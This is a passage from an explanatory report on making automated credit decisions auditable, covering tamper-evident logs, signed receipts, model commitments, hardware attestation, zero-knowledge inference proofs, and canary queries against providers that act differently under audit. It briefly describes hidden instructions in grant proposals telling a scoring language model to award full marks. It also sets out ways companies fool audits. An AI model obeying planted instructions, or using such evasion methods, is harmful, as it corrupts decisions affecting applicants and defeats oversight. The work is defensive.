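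A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose an auditor noted the root when the log held six decisions, R6 = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N56), and now receives R8. The program sends N1234, N56 and N78. The auditor checks that the first two produce R6 and that all three produce R8. Since the same N1234 and N56 are used to produce both roots, the first six decisions are unchanged and in the same order. If the lender had altered Anna's record in between, no set of hashes would produce both roots.

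*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted Merkle trees, which were already well known, to logs whose keeper nobody trusts. Earlier designs could detect tampering within one version of a log, but comparing two versions meant going through every entry between them. In a log of 80 million computer events, proving that any given event was present took about 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, fast enough to record the lender's month of decisions in six seconds.

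They also showed how to prove that a list of search results is complete. Each record carries a label, such as "refused", and each hash higher in the tree covers a summary of the labels below it. An auditor could ask for all refusals and receive proof that the program had skipped only parts of the tree that contained no refusals. This would help the consumer group looking for incoherent pairs, because a lender could no longer hand over Anna's refusal while holding back Ben's approval. It works only for decisions that are in the log and correctly labelled.

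### Replaced logs

The proofs compare records with a root, so they cannot detect a change if someone replaces both. Zhang acknowledges that a person with full control of the computer could stop the logging program, change the stored data and build a new tree, and that the system does not defend against this. A tree also does not prevent its keeper from maintaining two logs, one for Anna and one for the regulator, each with valid proofs.

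Bindschaedler and colleagues tested layers of protection by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten, missing those to the last event because nothing came after it. With Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, they caught all of them. But neither layer detected a forked log, a second version that was internally consistent, at any position. They detected every fork, but only by comparing the log with roots published earlier on a blockchain.

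Publishing roots where the log's keeper cannot change them is called anchoring. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper, among other places. The keeper can also send roots to a timestamping authority, a public log that outsiders monitor, or a blockchain. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on an intermediary, but a timestamping authority or public log may be cheaper and simpler when they have an agreed auditor. The lender would have such an auditor, since the proposal depends on an agreed third party. In *Mandato*, a design that has not yet been tested, Racioppi (2026) proposes "qualified" timestamps from providers that EU law recognises, because courts must then presume the integrity of the data.

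Until the next anchor, the keeper can still rewrite recent entries. If the lender's log sent out a root every hour, about 14 decisions would be open to rewriting at any time. At the prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, 720 anchors a month would cost about $5,000 on the main Ethereum blockchain but less than $2 on a cheaper network built on top of it, so cost is no reason to leave long gaps between anchors. The more likely failure is that nobody compares the roots. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows no one will check a particular root can tamper freely with the entries under it. They assume that at least one honest auditor collects roots from several sources.

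### Missing decisions

If a decision is never logged, the log does not show that it is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals, and the system protects only the events it receives. Anchoring does not reveal the omission either, because the roots of an incomplete log are still consistent with one another.

One remedy is to prevent a decision from taking effect unless it is recorded. In Racioppi's design, AI agents reach other systems only through a gateway that logs each request, and those systems reject connections from anywhere else. The lender's payment system could likewise block payment of any loan whose approval was not in the log. But this works only for approvals. The lender can turn Anna down by letter without making a payment, so a refusal could still go unlogged, and refusals are the decisions most likely to embarrass the lender.

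A receipt is the better safeguard for refusals. The auditing program signs a short statement that it has stored Anna's record, and the lender must print this statement on her letter, perhaps as a scannable code. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it, so the lender cannot forge the receipt. If the program later fails to produce the record, Anna has proof that it existed. If her letter has no valid receipt, she knows that something is wrong.

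Receipts can expose large omissions even if few applicants check them. Suppose the lender leaves 1,000 refusals out of the log and each of those applicants has an independent 1% chance of checking. The probability that nobody checks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the lender leaves out only ten refusals, that probability is about 90%. Automatic checks would make detection more likely, for instance if a consumer organisation offered an app that scanned the letters and forwarded the receipts to an auditor.

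### What a durable receipt costs

If the program signs a receipt before it has saved the record, a power failure in between can destroy the evidence while the lender's decision stands. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that every design must choose between signing quickly and being certain that the record is saved. The paper describes a prototype in which each receipt identifies the request, the stored record and its sequence number, and shows whether the record had reached permanent storage when the program signed.

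The prototype numbers records consecutively and stops altogether if it fails to save one. If the same request arrives twice, it returns the original receipt, but it rejects a request that reuses an old identifier with different content. After a restart, it discards an unfinished last entry but will not open a log with a damaged or missing record. It later groups the records into Merkle trees and signs each root together with a hash of the previous signed statement.

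Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four simultaneous streams of requests.

| What happens before the reply | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Record written and signed, but not yet in permanent storage | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Record's data forced into permanent storage | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Data and file details forced into permanent storage | 16.0 ms | 244 |

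Waiting for permanent storage cuts capacity by a factor of more than 100, and extra streams do not help because records must wait their turn to be numbered. This might be too slow for a payment network. Recording the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions would take about 42 seconds in total, so the lender has no good technical reason to release a decision before recording it. Building and signing a tree over 100,000 records took another 97 milliseconds.

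These figures come from a single machine applying a simple text-matching rule, with no network. A program on the operator's premises would respond more slowly, but the delay would hardly matter for a loan. A bigger drawback is that a strict rule against unrecorded decisions would stop the lender from lending whenever the auditing program broke down. Beshane also lists attacks that the receipts do not prevent. For example, a dishonest holder of the signing key could keep two logs, or someone could replace the whole log with an older, valid copy. A retained receipt or a published root would expose the older copy, but only if someone checked the log against it.

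### Keeping the record private

The log would collect the debts, jobs and addresses of 10,000 people a month in one place, so thieves might target it and people with access might misuse it. The tree needs only hashes, so the program can encrypt the applications and store them elsewhere.

Hashing alone does not keep a value secret if it has few possible values. Anna's monthly debt payments are probably a whole number of euros below 5,000, and an ordinary computer can hash all 5,000 candidates in well under a second. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and to keep that number secret until someone needs to check the value. This also allows selective disclosure. To let an auditor check the claim about her debts, Anna reveals the €700 and its random number. The auditor recomputes the hash and finds it in her record without learning her address. Racioppi's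 design similarly keeps sensitive values out of the log by storing hash commitments that permit later disclosure.

Bindschaedler and colleagues disclose whole records instead. They encrypt each record with its own key, so an auditor investigating three cases gets three keys and can read nothing else. Kao (2026) points out in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that even unreadable records can reveal something by their length. A long record might indicate a scan in a medical log or a disputed application in the lender's. Kao therefore gives every record the same number of fixed-length fields.

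Deletion is harder to reconcile with a log that nobody can change. The GDPR limits how long the lender and the operator may keep personal data, yet removing Anna's leaf from the tree would invalidate the proofs of everyone else in it. The program can instead destroy the key to her encrypted application. Her hash stays in the tree and the other proofs still work, but nobody can read her data. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting a single record's key is not enough in their system, because the program can derive it again from the key for the whole batch. Deleting the batch key is not enough either, because that key is derived from a master secret. Independent random keys would avoid this problem, and 10,000 of them take up only about 320 kilobytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention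 policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

A lender might also delete awkward cases early. Crosby and Wallach's labels offer some protection. If each record carries the date its retention period ends, and each hash in the tree covers the latest date below it, an auditor can see whether a deleted part of the log contained anything the lender still had to keep. After a lawful deletion, nobody can re-examine the decision, so the retention period effectively sets a deadline for complaints.

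### False entries in an unalterable record

The methods described so far protect a record after it enters the log, but they do not ensure that the record is true. The system for detecting payment fraud described in *Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026) illustrates this limitation. A model on an ordinary server estimates the probability that a payment request is fraudulent and computes SHAP values to explain the estimate. The system writes the request, the estimate and the five largest SHAP values to a blockchain before any manager can approve the payment. A program on the blockchain releases the money only after it has recorded all the approvals.

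Wang simulated a finance manager who approves five fraudulent payments, worth $50,000 in total, that the model had flagged. He could delete the warnings from an ordinary database, but on the blockchain they remain for auditors to find. Recording each payment on the Polygon network costs between $0.002 and $0.008, or $20 to $80 for 10,000 payments. Wang advises against a private blockchain run by one company because its administrator could rewrite the records, as in an ordinary database.

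Wang also makes the stronger claim that recording explanations with the predictions prevents "explanation shopping", in which someone generates several explanations and picks the most favourable, and makes fabricated reasons impossible. This is true only of reasons invented after the entry is recorded. Wang concedes that an attacker who controls the server could manipulate predictions or fabricate explanations before they reach the blockchain. The lender could likewise choose to give Anna's debts rather than her district as the reason before it submits the case. The log would preserve that choice, and her 448-byte proof would be valid.

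The entry still commits the lender to one account of the decision, so the lender cannot give Anna one reason in October and a judge another in March. An examiner can also test the recorded reason by running the recorded input through the model, but this test is useful only if the lender hands over the model it used for the decision. Wang suggests registering a hash of the model in advance and having the server attach it to every prediction, but acknowledges that a compromised server could still run a different model.

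## Proving which model made a recorded decision

Suppose the lender has two models that are identical except that Model A takes off 6 points for Anna's district and Model B does not use the district. The lender decides with Model A but shows the auditor Model B. Rerunning Anna's recorded application would expose the substitution, because Model B gives her 54 points and her record contains 48. But after making the decisions, the lender could build a third model that is complex enough to reproduce the recorded scores without using the district. The auditor therefore needs to know that the lender fixed its model before making the decisions, and that this model produced each recorded score.

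### Committing to a model

The lender can commit to one model by publishing a cryptographic commitment before the first decision. The simplest commitment is a hash of the model file together with a long random number that the lender keeps secret. The lender cannot later swap models without detection, and the random number prevents competitors from identifying a simple model by hashing every possible version.

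A commitment can also cover the training data. *ZKBoost* (2026) deals with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and are common in credit scoring. The developer commits to the training data and the trees separately, and can prove in zero knowledge that the training procedure produced those trees from those data.

A commitment alone does not show that the lender used the committed model. The lender could commit to Model B, attach Model B's hash to every record and still make its decisions with Model A.

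If the lender gives the operator the committed model, the operator can rerun the recorded applications on it. A credit model can process 10,000 applications in seconds, and every score should match the recorded one. The lender committed to the model before it saw the applications, so it could not have tailored the model to them. This is probably the best method for a small model if the lender trusts the operator to keep the model secret.

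Large neural networks are harder to rerun exactly. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the rounded arithmetic they normally use gives slightly different results depending on the software routines, the order of additions and the number of requests the server processes together. Many lenders would also refuse to hand over a valuable model, and their alternatives are trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs.

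### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area where code runs protected from the machine's owner. Recent server processors can protect an entire virtual machine this way, encrypting its memory so that neither the lender's administrators nor a cloud company can read it. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report of which software was loaded in a TEE. The lender and the operator would use attestation as follows.

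1. The operator draws up a list of approved hashes for the scoring software, its settings and the committed model.
2. The lender starts the TEE, and the hardware hashes what it loads. The result is called a measurement. Changing a single weight or the pass mark would change it.
3. The operator sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that never leaves the hardware.
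5. The operator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement against the approved list, and the nonce against the one it sent.

The nonce prevents the lender from sending an old report from when it ran the approved model, and the certificates prevent it from imitating a TEE on an ordinary computer. Because the measurement is a hash, the operator can confirm that the approved model is loaded without seeing its weights.

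### One case through an attested bundle

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to public agencies' use of a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring criteria so that researchers do not tailor proposals to them, but a rejected researcher needs a way to have the score checked. The design passes each proposal through five layers and produces an "attested evaluation bundle" for it.

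1. Intake takes place outside the TEE. The agency's software hashes the original file, removes invisible content and hashes the cleaned text. It logs both hashes and reports anything suspicious, such as hidden instructions telling the model to award full marks.
2. At start-up, the processor measures the software, model, scoring criteria and prompt that the TEE loads. An independent verifier compares the signed measurement with a reference manifest. This is the approved list, which the agency signed when it adopted the policy and stored in a public log.
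3. During scoring, software in the TEE checks the cleaned text against its logged hash and combines it with the prompt and the criteria. It hashes this full input, runs the model and hashes the output.
4. The same software then signs a bundle that contains the four hashes, the measurement, the attestation report, a timestamp from a trusted authority and the output itself. It generates the signing key inside the TEE, and the attestation report certifies that key.
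5. The agency writes the bundle to a tamper-evident log, for example one that uses a Merkle tree.

An appeals board can then check for several kinds of tampering. If an official changed the score afterwards, the output will not match its hash. If the agency used a different model or different criteria, the measurement will not match the manifest. If someone removed pages before scoring, either the original file will not match its hash or the cleaned text will not follow from the original. The TEE also prevents a cloud company from reading the model. Bicakci accepts that researchers could still infer some of the model's preferences from many published results, and that the cleaning step will miss new ways of hiding instructions.

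For Anna, the original file would be her application form and the output her score of 48. A form that contains only numbers leaves little room for hidden instructions, but the lender still has to convert her start date into 12 months in the job. If the lender does this at intake, outside the TEE, the measurement does not cover it, and the auditor has to repeat the conversion from the original form. Doing the conversion inside the TEE would be safer.

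A human panel makes the funding decision, and the agency records it separately from the model's output. This separation is another feature that suits grants better than loans. If a loan officer overruled the model and refused an applicant who had scored 60, the bundle for that score would still be valid, so the lender's bundle should also cover the final decision.

Bicakci says attestation shows only that the declared process ran on unaltered input. The decision may still be bad because the model is badly calibrated or biased, or because the criteria are flawed. In Anna's case, the bundle would also certify the 6-point deduction for her district. Bicakci gives no measurements of a working system and advises agencies to measure the costs themselves.

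### What attestation costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for a closely related problem, in which a company passes an audit with one model and then serves customers another. The protocol has three steps.

1. The company can first have a TEE compress its model. The TEE publishes a report that links the hash of the compressed version to that of the original.
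2. For the audit, the company loads the model into a TEE and the auditor loads the tests, both in encrypted form. Neither side sees the other's material. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a report that links the result to the hashes of the model and the tests.
3. When customers use the model, the TEE accepts only a model whose hash appears in that report. Each customer receives a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

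With such a statement, Anna would have evidence that her refusal came from the same model that the auditor had tested.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the TEE with ordinary processors and with a graphics processor (GPU) running the uncompressed model. Speed and cost are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

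| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The article reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio is for four ordinary cores without a TEE. At the article's prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because these enclaves cannot use a GPU. The TEE reduced speed by only about 10%, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in TEE support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

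A typical credit model runs quickly on an ordinary processor, so the lender would avoid the GPU problem. The lender's main expense would be a somewhat larger server.

### Checking what happens after start-up

A measurement describes the TEE when it starts. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that an attacker who exploits a software fault could later change the weights in memory, overwrite an output or send a request to the wrong model. If the lender keeps its models for personal loans, car loans and mortgages in one TEE, the measurement would be the same whichever model scored Anna.

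EVOLVE adds checks while the model runs. When the developer builds the program, a tool rewrites it so that indirect calls and most memory writes first go through a monitor. Indirect calls are jumps to code whose location the program computes as it runs. The monitor is part of the TEE's firmware, so the start-up measurement covers it too.

For each request, the monitor allows only the requested model's code to write to the output area. It also keeps four flags, which show whether

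- the requested model started
- it finished
- every checked memory write was permitted
- every checked indirect call was permitted.

The monitor puts the input, the output and the flags into the hardware-signed report. If any flag has failed, the verifier rejects the result.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on Intel hardware with groups of decision trees and small neural networks, trained on five public datasets. Requests took on average 1.07 times as long as without EVOLVE for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73 times. The trees slowed less because they write to memory less often, and each checked write takes about half a microsecond. The largest model, a 29-megabyte collection of 246 trees, showed no measurable slowdown. The largest delay in any test was 1.9 milliseconds, which would add 19 seconds to the lender's 10,000 monthly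 decisions.

The prototype is much less suitable for large language models. It runs programs without an ordinary operating system, and its monitor cannot detect memory writes on a GPU. The monitor also does not check whether the model's weights are overwritten, so protecting them presumably depends on keeping them in read-only memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified only the monitor's basic checks.

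### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical alternative to the chip's signature. The lender proves that it knows weights that match its commitment and that produce a score of 48 points from Anna's data. The operator sees the commitment, the data and the score but learns nothing else about the weights.

The lender first expresses the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. In a neural network, most of these calculations are very long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common method called sumcheck, which lets a verifier check a sum without adding up all its terms.

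Anna's deductions of 8, 4, 6 and 2 points show how it works. If we label them with the coordinates (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the formula g(x, y) = 8 − 2x − 4y gives the deduction for each pair of coordinates. The lender has committed to g and claims that the four deductions add up to 20.

1. The lender sends p(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 12 − 4x. The operator checks that p(0) + p(1) = 12 + 8 = 20.
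2. The operator picks a random number, say 5, and calculates p(5) = −8.
3. The lender sends q(y) = g(5, y) = −2 − 4y. The operator checks that q(0) + q(1) = −2 − 6 = −8.
4. The operator picks another random number, say 3, and calculates q(3) = −14. The lender then opens its commitment at this one point to show that g(5, 3) is also −14.

To claim a total of 14 and hide the district's 6 points, the lender would have to send a false line in place of p(x). Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at the operator's random number. The lender would then also need a false q(y), which would almost certainly fail at the last step. Solberg's system draws these random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. The method takes n rounds for a sum of 2ⁿ terms, so a billion terms take 30 rounds.

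In this simple version, the lines reveal some information about the deductions. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by mixing in random values. For steps that are not sums, such as comparing a debt with a threshold, the prover can show that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

Such proofs are slow to produce because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, using arithmetic that AI chips aren't designed for. But proving times have fallen quickly. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, developed proofs for language models because companies might secretly run a smaller model to save money. Its system handled GPT-2, a small, early language model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which handles a model about 3,000 times as large. The table also includes Solberg's Sable and zkLLM, a 2024 system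 whose results Xia and colleagues list.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 124 million | about 32 | 21.8 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 | about 9 seconds | Yes |

The comparison is rough because the hardware differed, and zkGPT did not use a GPU. FlashProve's time is an average for requests processed in batches, and its model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token. Short inputs can also take a long time to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that another system, DeepProve, took 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 on 32 processor threads. Increasing the input from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by only about 1.8, so a large part of the time must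 be the same regardless of input length.

Preparing the commitment also takes longer than hashing a file. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured between 124 and 142 seconds per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for a model with 13 billion. The lender would do this once per model version.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives enough figures to estimate what FlashProve would cost a lender that used such a large model. It produces proofs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. If the lender handled 10,000 applications a month at 1,024 tokens each, proving them would occupy that GPU for about 26 hours. The proofs would take up 188 gigabytes, and the operator would need about 47 hours to check them at 17 seconds each. The initial commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, which is more than a century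 of the lender's applications. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary use of the model, but this is affordable for a loan. Zero-knowledge proofs for large language models, which Bicakci still considered prohibitively expensive in April 2026, are no longer so for decisions that can wait a little for their proofs.

The operator could reduce the computation further by demanding proofs for only a random sample of decisions, chosen after the lender has logged them. If 1% of the recorded scores did not come from the committed model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

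Sable is also cheap, at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or $640 for 10,000 requests. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The lender would reach that number in two months, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. A Sable proof does cover every token of a reply, whereas FlashProve by default checks only the next token after a given text, according to Solberg. That default would be enough if the model answered "approve" or "refuse" in one token, but not if it wrote a letter of reasons.

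### What the proofs leave out

These systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, which does not always match the original's output. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version picks a different next token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable the figure is 13.7%. Song (2026) warns in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest company may therefore be unable to prove an answer that its original model gave. The lender can avoid this by making its decisions with the whole-number version. That should be easy for a model made of decision trees, which mostly compares numbers and adds up fixed values.

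Song instead leaves the model unchanged and proves that randomly selected parts of its calculation are correct, allowing for rounding. The default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. Lowering this threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the resources.

Other sampling methods make similar compromises. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a full run of the same model. Sampling works well for catching a company that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but less well for loans, where a small change to one score can reverse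 the decision.

Song also points out that a proof shows a company has a valid calculation, but not which machine performed it. The lender could therefore decide with Model A and produce the proof with Model B. This would work only for applicants who get the same score from both models. The lender would still be caught in Anna's case, because she received 48 points and Model B gives her 54.

### Trust in chips and software

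Attestation requires trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the hardware's ability to keep secrets. Researchers have found weaknesses in several kinds of TEE. Some let an attacker infer protected data from side effects such as timing, and others let whoever controls the host machine interfere with the program. Manufacturers can fix some of these faults with updates. The measurement can cover firmware, so an operator can also reject versions with known faults.

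The lender's case is harder than the usual one, in which a customer wants protection from a cloud company. Here the lender is the possible attacker, and it might own the machine and have unlimited physical access to it. EVOLVE's security claims exclude physical attacks, so it would be sensible to keep the server in a data centre that the lender does not control.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because one broken TEE is enough to expose the model.

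Zero-knowledge proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks them, not on a chip maker. FlashProve comes with a fast verifier and a slower reference verifier written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified, and a bug in it could reveal the lender's weights.

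### The approved list and the inputs

Attestation also depends on the approved list. In Bicakci's design, the agency signs its own manifest. He recognises that this is a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the manifest, and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations to maintain it. For the lender, the operator could do this.

Whoever keeps the list has to know what the hashes stand for. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) observe in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* that fully transparent attestation requires sharing all the deployment code and often the model itself. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol partly avoids this because the list can include a secret model's hash with the model's audit results.

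If the list contains several approved models, the lender could also abuse it by sending applicants from Anna's district to a stricter model that the operator approved for a different product. EVOLVE would confirm that the requested model ran, but the lender chooses which model to request. The operator therefore also needs a fixed rule that assigns each application to a model, and should check the log against that rule.

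Finally, the right model can still receive the wrong data. If the lender enters Anna's monthly debt payments as €900 instead of €700, the approved model will give her a lower score, and both the attestation and the zero-knowledge proof will still be valid. Anna can detect this error if she keeps a copy of her application and compares it with the record. She cannot check the default rate in her district this way, because the lender supplies that figure. If the figure comes from an outside agency, the agency could sign it, and the scoring software could reject any figure without a valid signature.

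## Catching a system that behaves differently under audit

Most audits of automated systems are periodic tests. The auditor sends a batch of queries through an interface that the company provides, and judges the company by its answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that auditors currently have to give notice of an audit. The company therefore knows when a test is under way and can often tell which queries come from the auditor. If it gives those queries more favourable decisions than it gives its customers, the test result is very weak evidence of how it treats customers.

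In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads they turned up, which cost less than checking all ads. Other discrepancies may have been accidental. For example, the revised text of *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers found significant differences between the data from TikTok's official interface and what users saw during the 2024 European Parliament elections.

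A lender can pass an audit by altering only a few answers. Suppose an auditor sends the lender 400 test applications, 200 from each of two groups, and accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points between their approval rates. If the true gap is 6 points, the lender can reduce it to 5 by changing two answers.

An auditing program on the live decision path has two advantages over such a test. It has a record of how the lender treats ordinary applicants, and it can mix test applications with real ones, so that the lender has to score them before it knows which are which. Sometimes the operator needs only the record. For example, it can compare approval rates between districts by counting the lender's 10,000 real decisions. The operator needs tests for cases that never occurred, such as Anna's application with a different address.

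### Why flexible models are harder to audit

A company can also behave well during a test and change its model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They assumed that the company could switch to any model of the same type that gave the same answers to the auditor's old queries, since the auditor might repeat those. They asked how far apart the fairness gaps of two such models could be. The fairness gap is one group's approval rate minus the other's, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the gaps of two models can differ by at most 2.

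For a type of model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the largest possible difference is

2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor has tested. An auditor who tests 10% of both groups gets 1.8, which is hardly better than knowing nothing. The formula depends only on how many cases the auditor tests in each group, so no method of choosing them can beat random sampling. Simple models are easier to audit because one answer limits the others. If the lender refused everyone above some level of debt, a refusal at €700 would show that it also refuses people who owe more.

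The experiments covered about 500 combinations of settings across linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees. More flexible models left more room for change after an audit. On two of the three datasets, the most flexible ones came close to the maximum of 2 even though the auditor had tested 10% of the data. Models tuned purely for accuracy were mostly easy to audit, at least on the two larger datasets. But a dishonest company could choose the settings that were hardest to audit and usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

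Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) later calculated in *Fairness Auditing* how much room a limited number of tests leaves. Suppose the lender's applicants form two groups of 5,000, and it approves 50% of one and 40% of the other. The widest possible gap would require it to reverse 2,500 refusals in the favoured group and 2,000 approvals in the other. If the auditor tests B of those 4,500 cases, the gap can still grow by

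(4,500 − B) / 5,000.

With 1,000 tests, all run on the right cases, it could still grow by 70 percentage points, from 10 to 80. This is a worst case, since no lender that wanted its loans repaid would use such a model. In experiments with ordinary classifiers, the changes were smaller than the theoretical limit, and they shrank as the number of tests grew.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that regulators need more than the ability to send queries, or should require certificates that they can check with little effort. The auditing program provides much of this. A lender that has committed to one model and must prove that that model made every decision cannot switch models unnoticed after a test, and the log records how the lender treated the applicants whom the auditor did not test.

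### Comparing test answers with real decisions

If the company controls the auditor's only source of information, the auditor cannot detect false answers that meet the fairness limit. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this and propose adding a second source that the company cannot manipulate, such as a record of what users receive. When the auditor can compare the two sources exactly, a single discrepancy proves manipulation.

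Outside auditors rarely have an exact match. In an experiment on census data, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor caught the manipulation 70% of the time after cross-checking 127 of 750 queries. With an honest company, wrong guesses would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. By the paper's formula, a company that falsified 10% of its answers would produce about 19. The auditor must measure the error rate of the guesses from independent data, because a company that could influence the rate could pass off false answers as wrong guesses.

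The auditing program's log removes the guesswork because the operator can use it to match a test exactly to a recorded decision. If the operator resubmits Anna's application as a test and gets 54 points instead of the recorded 48 from the same model version, that result alone shows that something is wrong.

### Canaries

Anna's resubmitted application is a canary, an audit query whose true answer the auditor already knows. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues give the probability that a set of canaries exposes manipulation as

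1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

Here n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number whose answers the company alters, k is the number of canaries, and q is the probability that the company cannot tell a canary from any other query. The calculation is the same as for incoherent pairs, with qm/n as the chance that one canary reveals an altered answer.

Suppose the lender alters 50 of 1,000 answers and cannot recognise any canaries, so q = 1. The auditor then has a 64% chance of detecting the manipulation with 20 canaries and a 99% chance with 90. If the lender recognises half the canaries, the auditor needs 182 for a 99% chance. If the lender recognises none but alters only 10 answers, the auditor needs 459, nearly half the audit.

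Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues suggest getting the true answers from paid volunteers or from the provider's public interface, and they warn that large numbers of canaries may be too costly. Volunteers could not say how a confidential credit model would score Anna, but the auditing program's log gains 10,000 known answers a month. But the lender has the same applications on file and might recognise a repeat. Running the scoring software in an attested TEE without access to old applications would make repeats much harder to recognise.

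The operator must also keep its canaries secret. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues studied an auditor who compares a company's answers with a labelled dataset and becomes suspicious if they differ too much. They proved that if the company knows what the auditor expects, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest. A public test set is therefore useless for this purpose, and the operator should retire a canary once the lender could have identified it.

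An auditor could leak the canaries deliberately. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors who collude with the company. Its system, AUDITOPUS, compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones. This could expose an auditor who began colluding later, but presumably not one who had colluded from the start.

### Hiding the audit queries

An auditor can hide which answers it reads instead of disguising individual queries. In R²esPIR, a protocol by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, the audit has three steps.

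1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company runs all of them through its model and commits to the answers.
2. The auditor picks a random sample and retrieves those answers without revealing which ones it has picked.
3. The auditor calculates the fairness gap in the sample and checks whether it is within the limit.

The second step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a database without showing the database's owner which entry it is. Suppose the company has four answers, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it. The company multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds the results, without decrypting anything. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. The protocol also lets the auditor verify that the company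 used the answers it had committed to.

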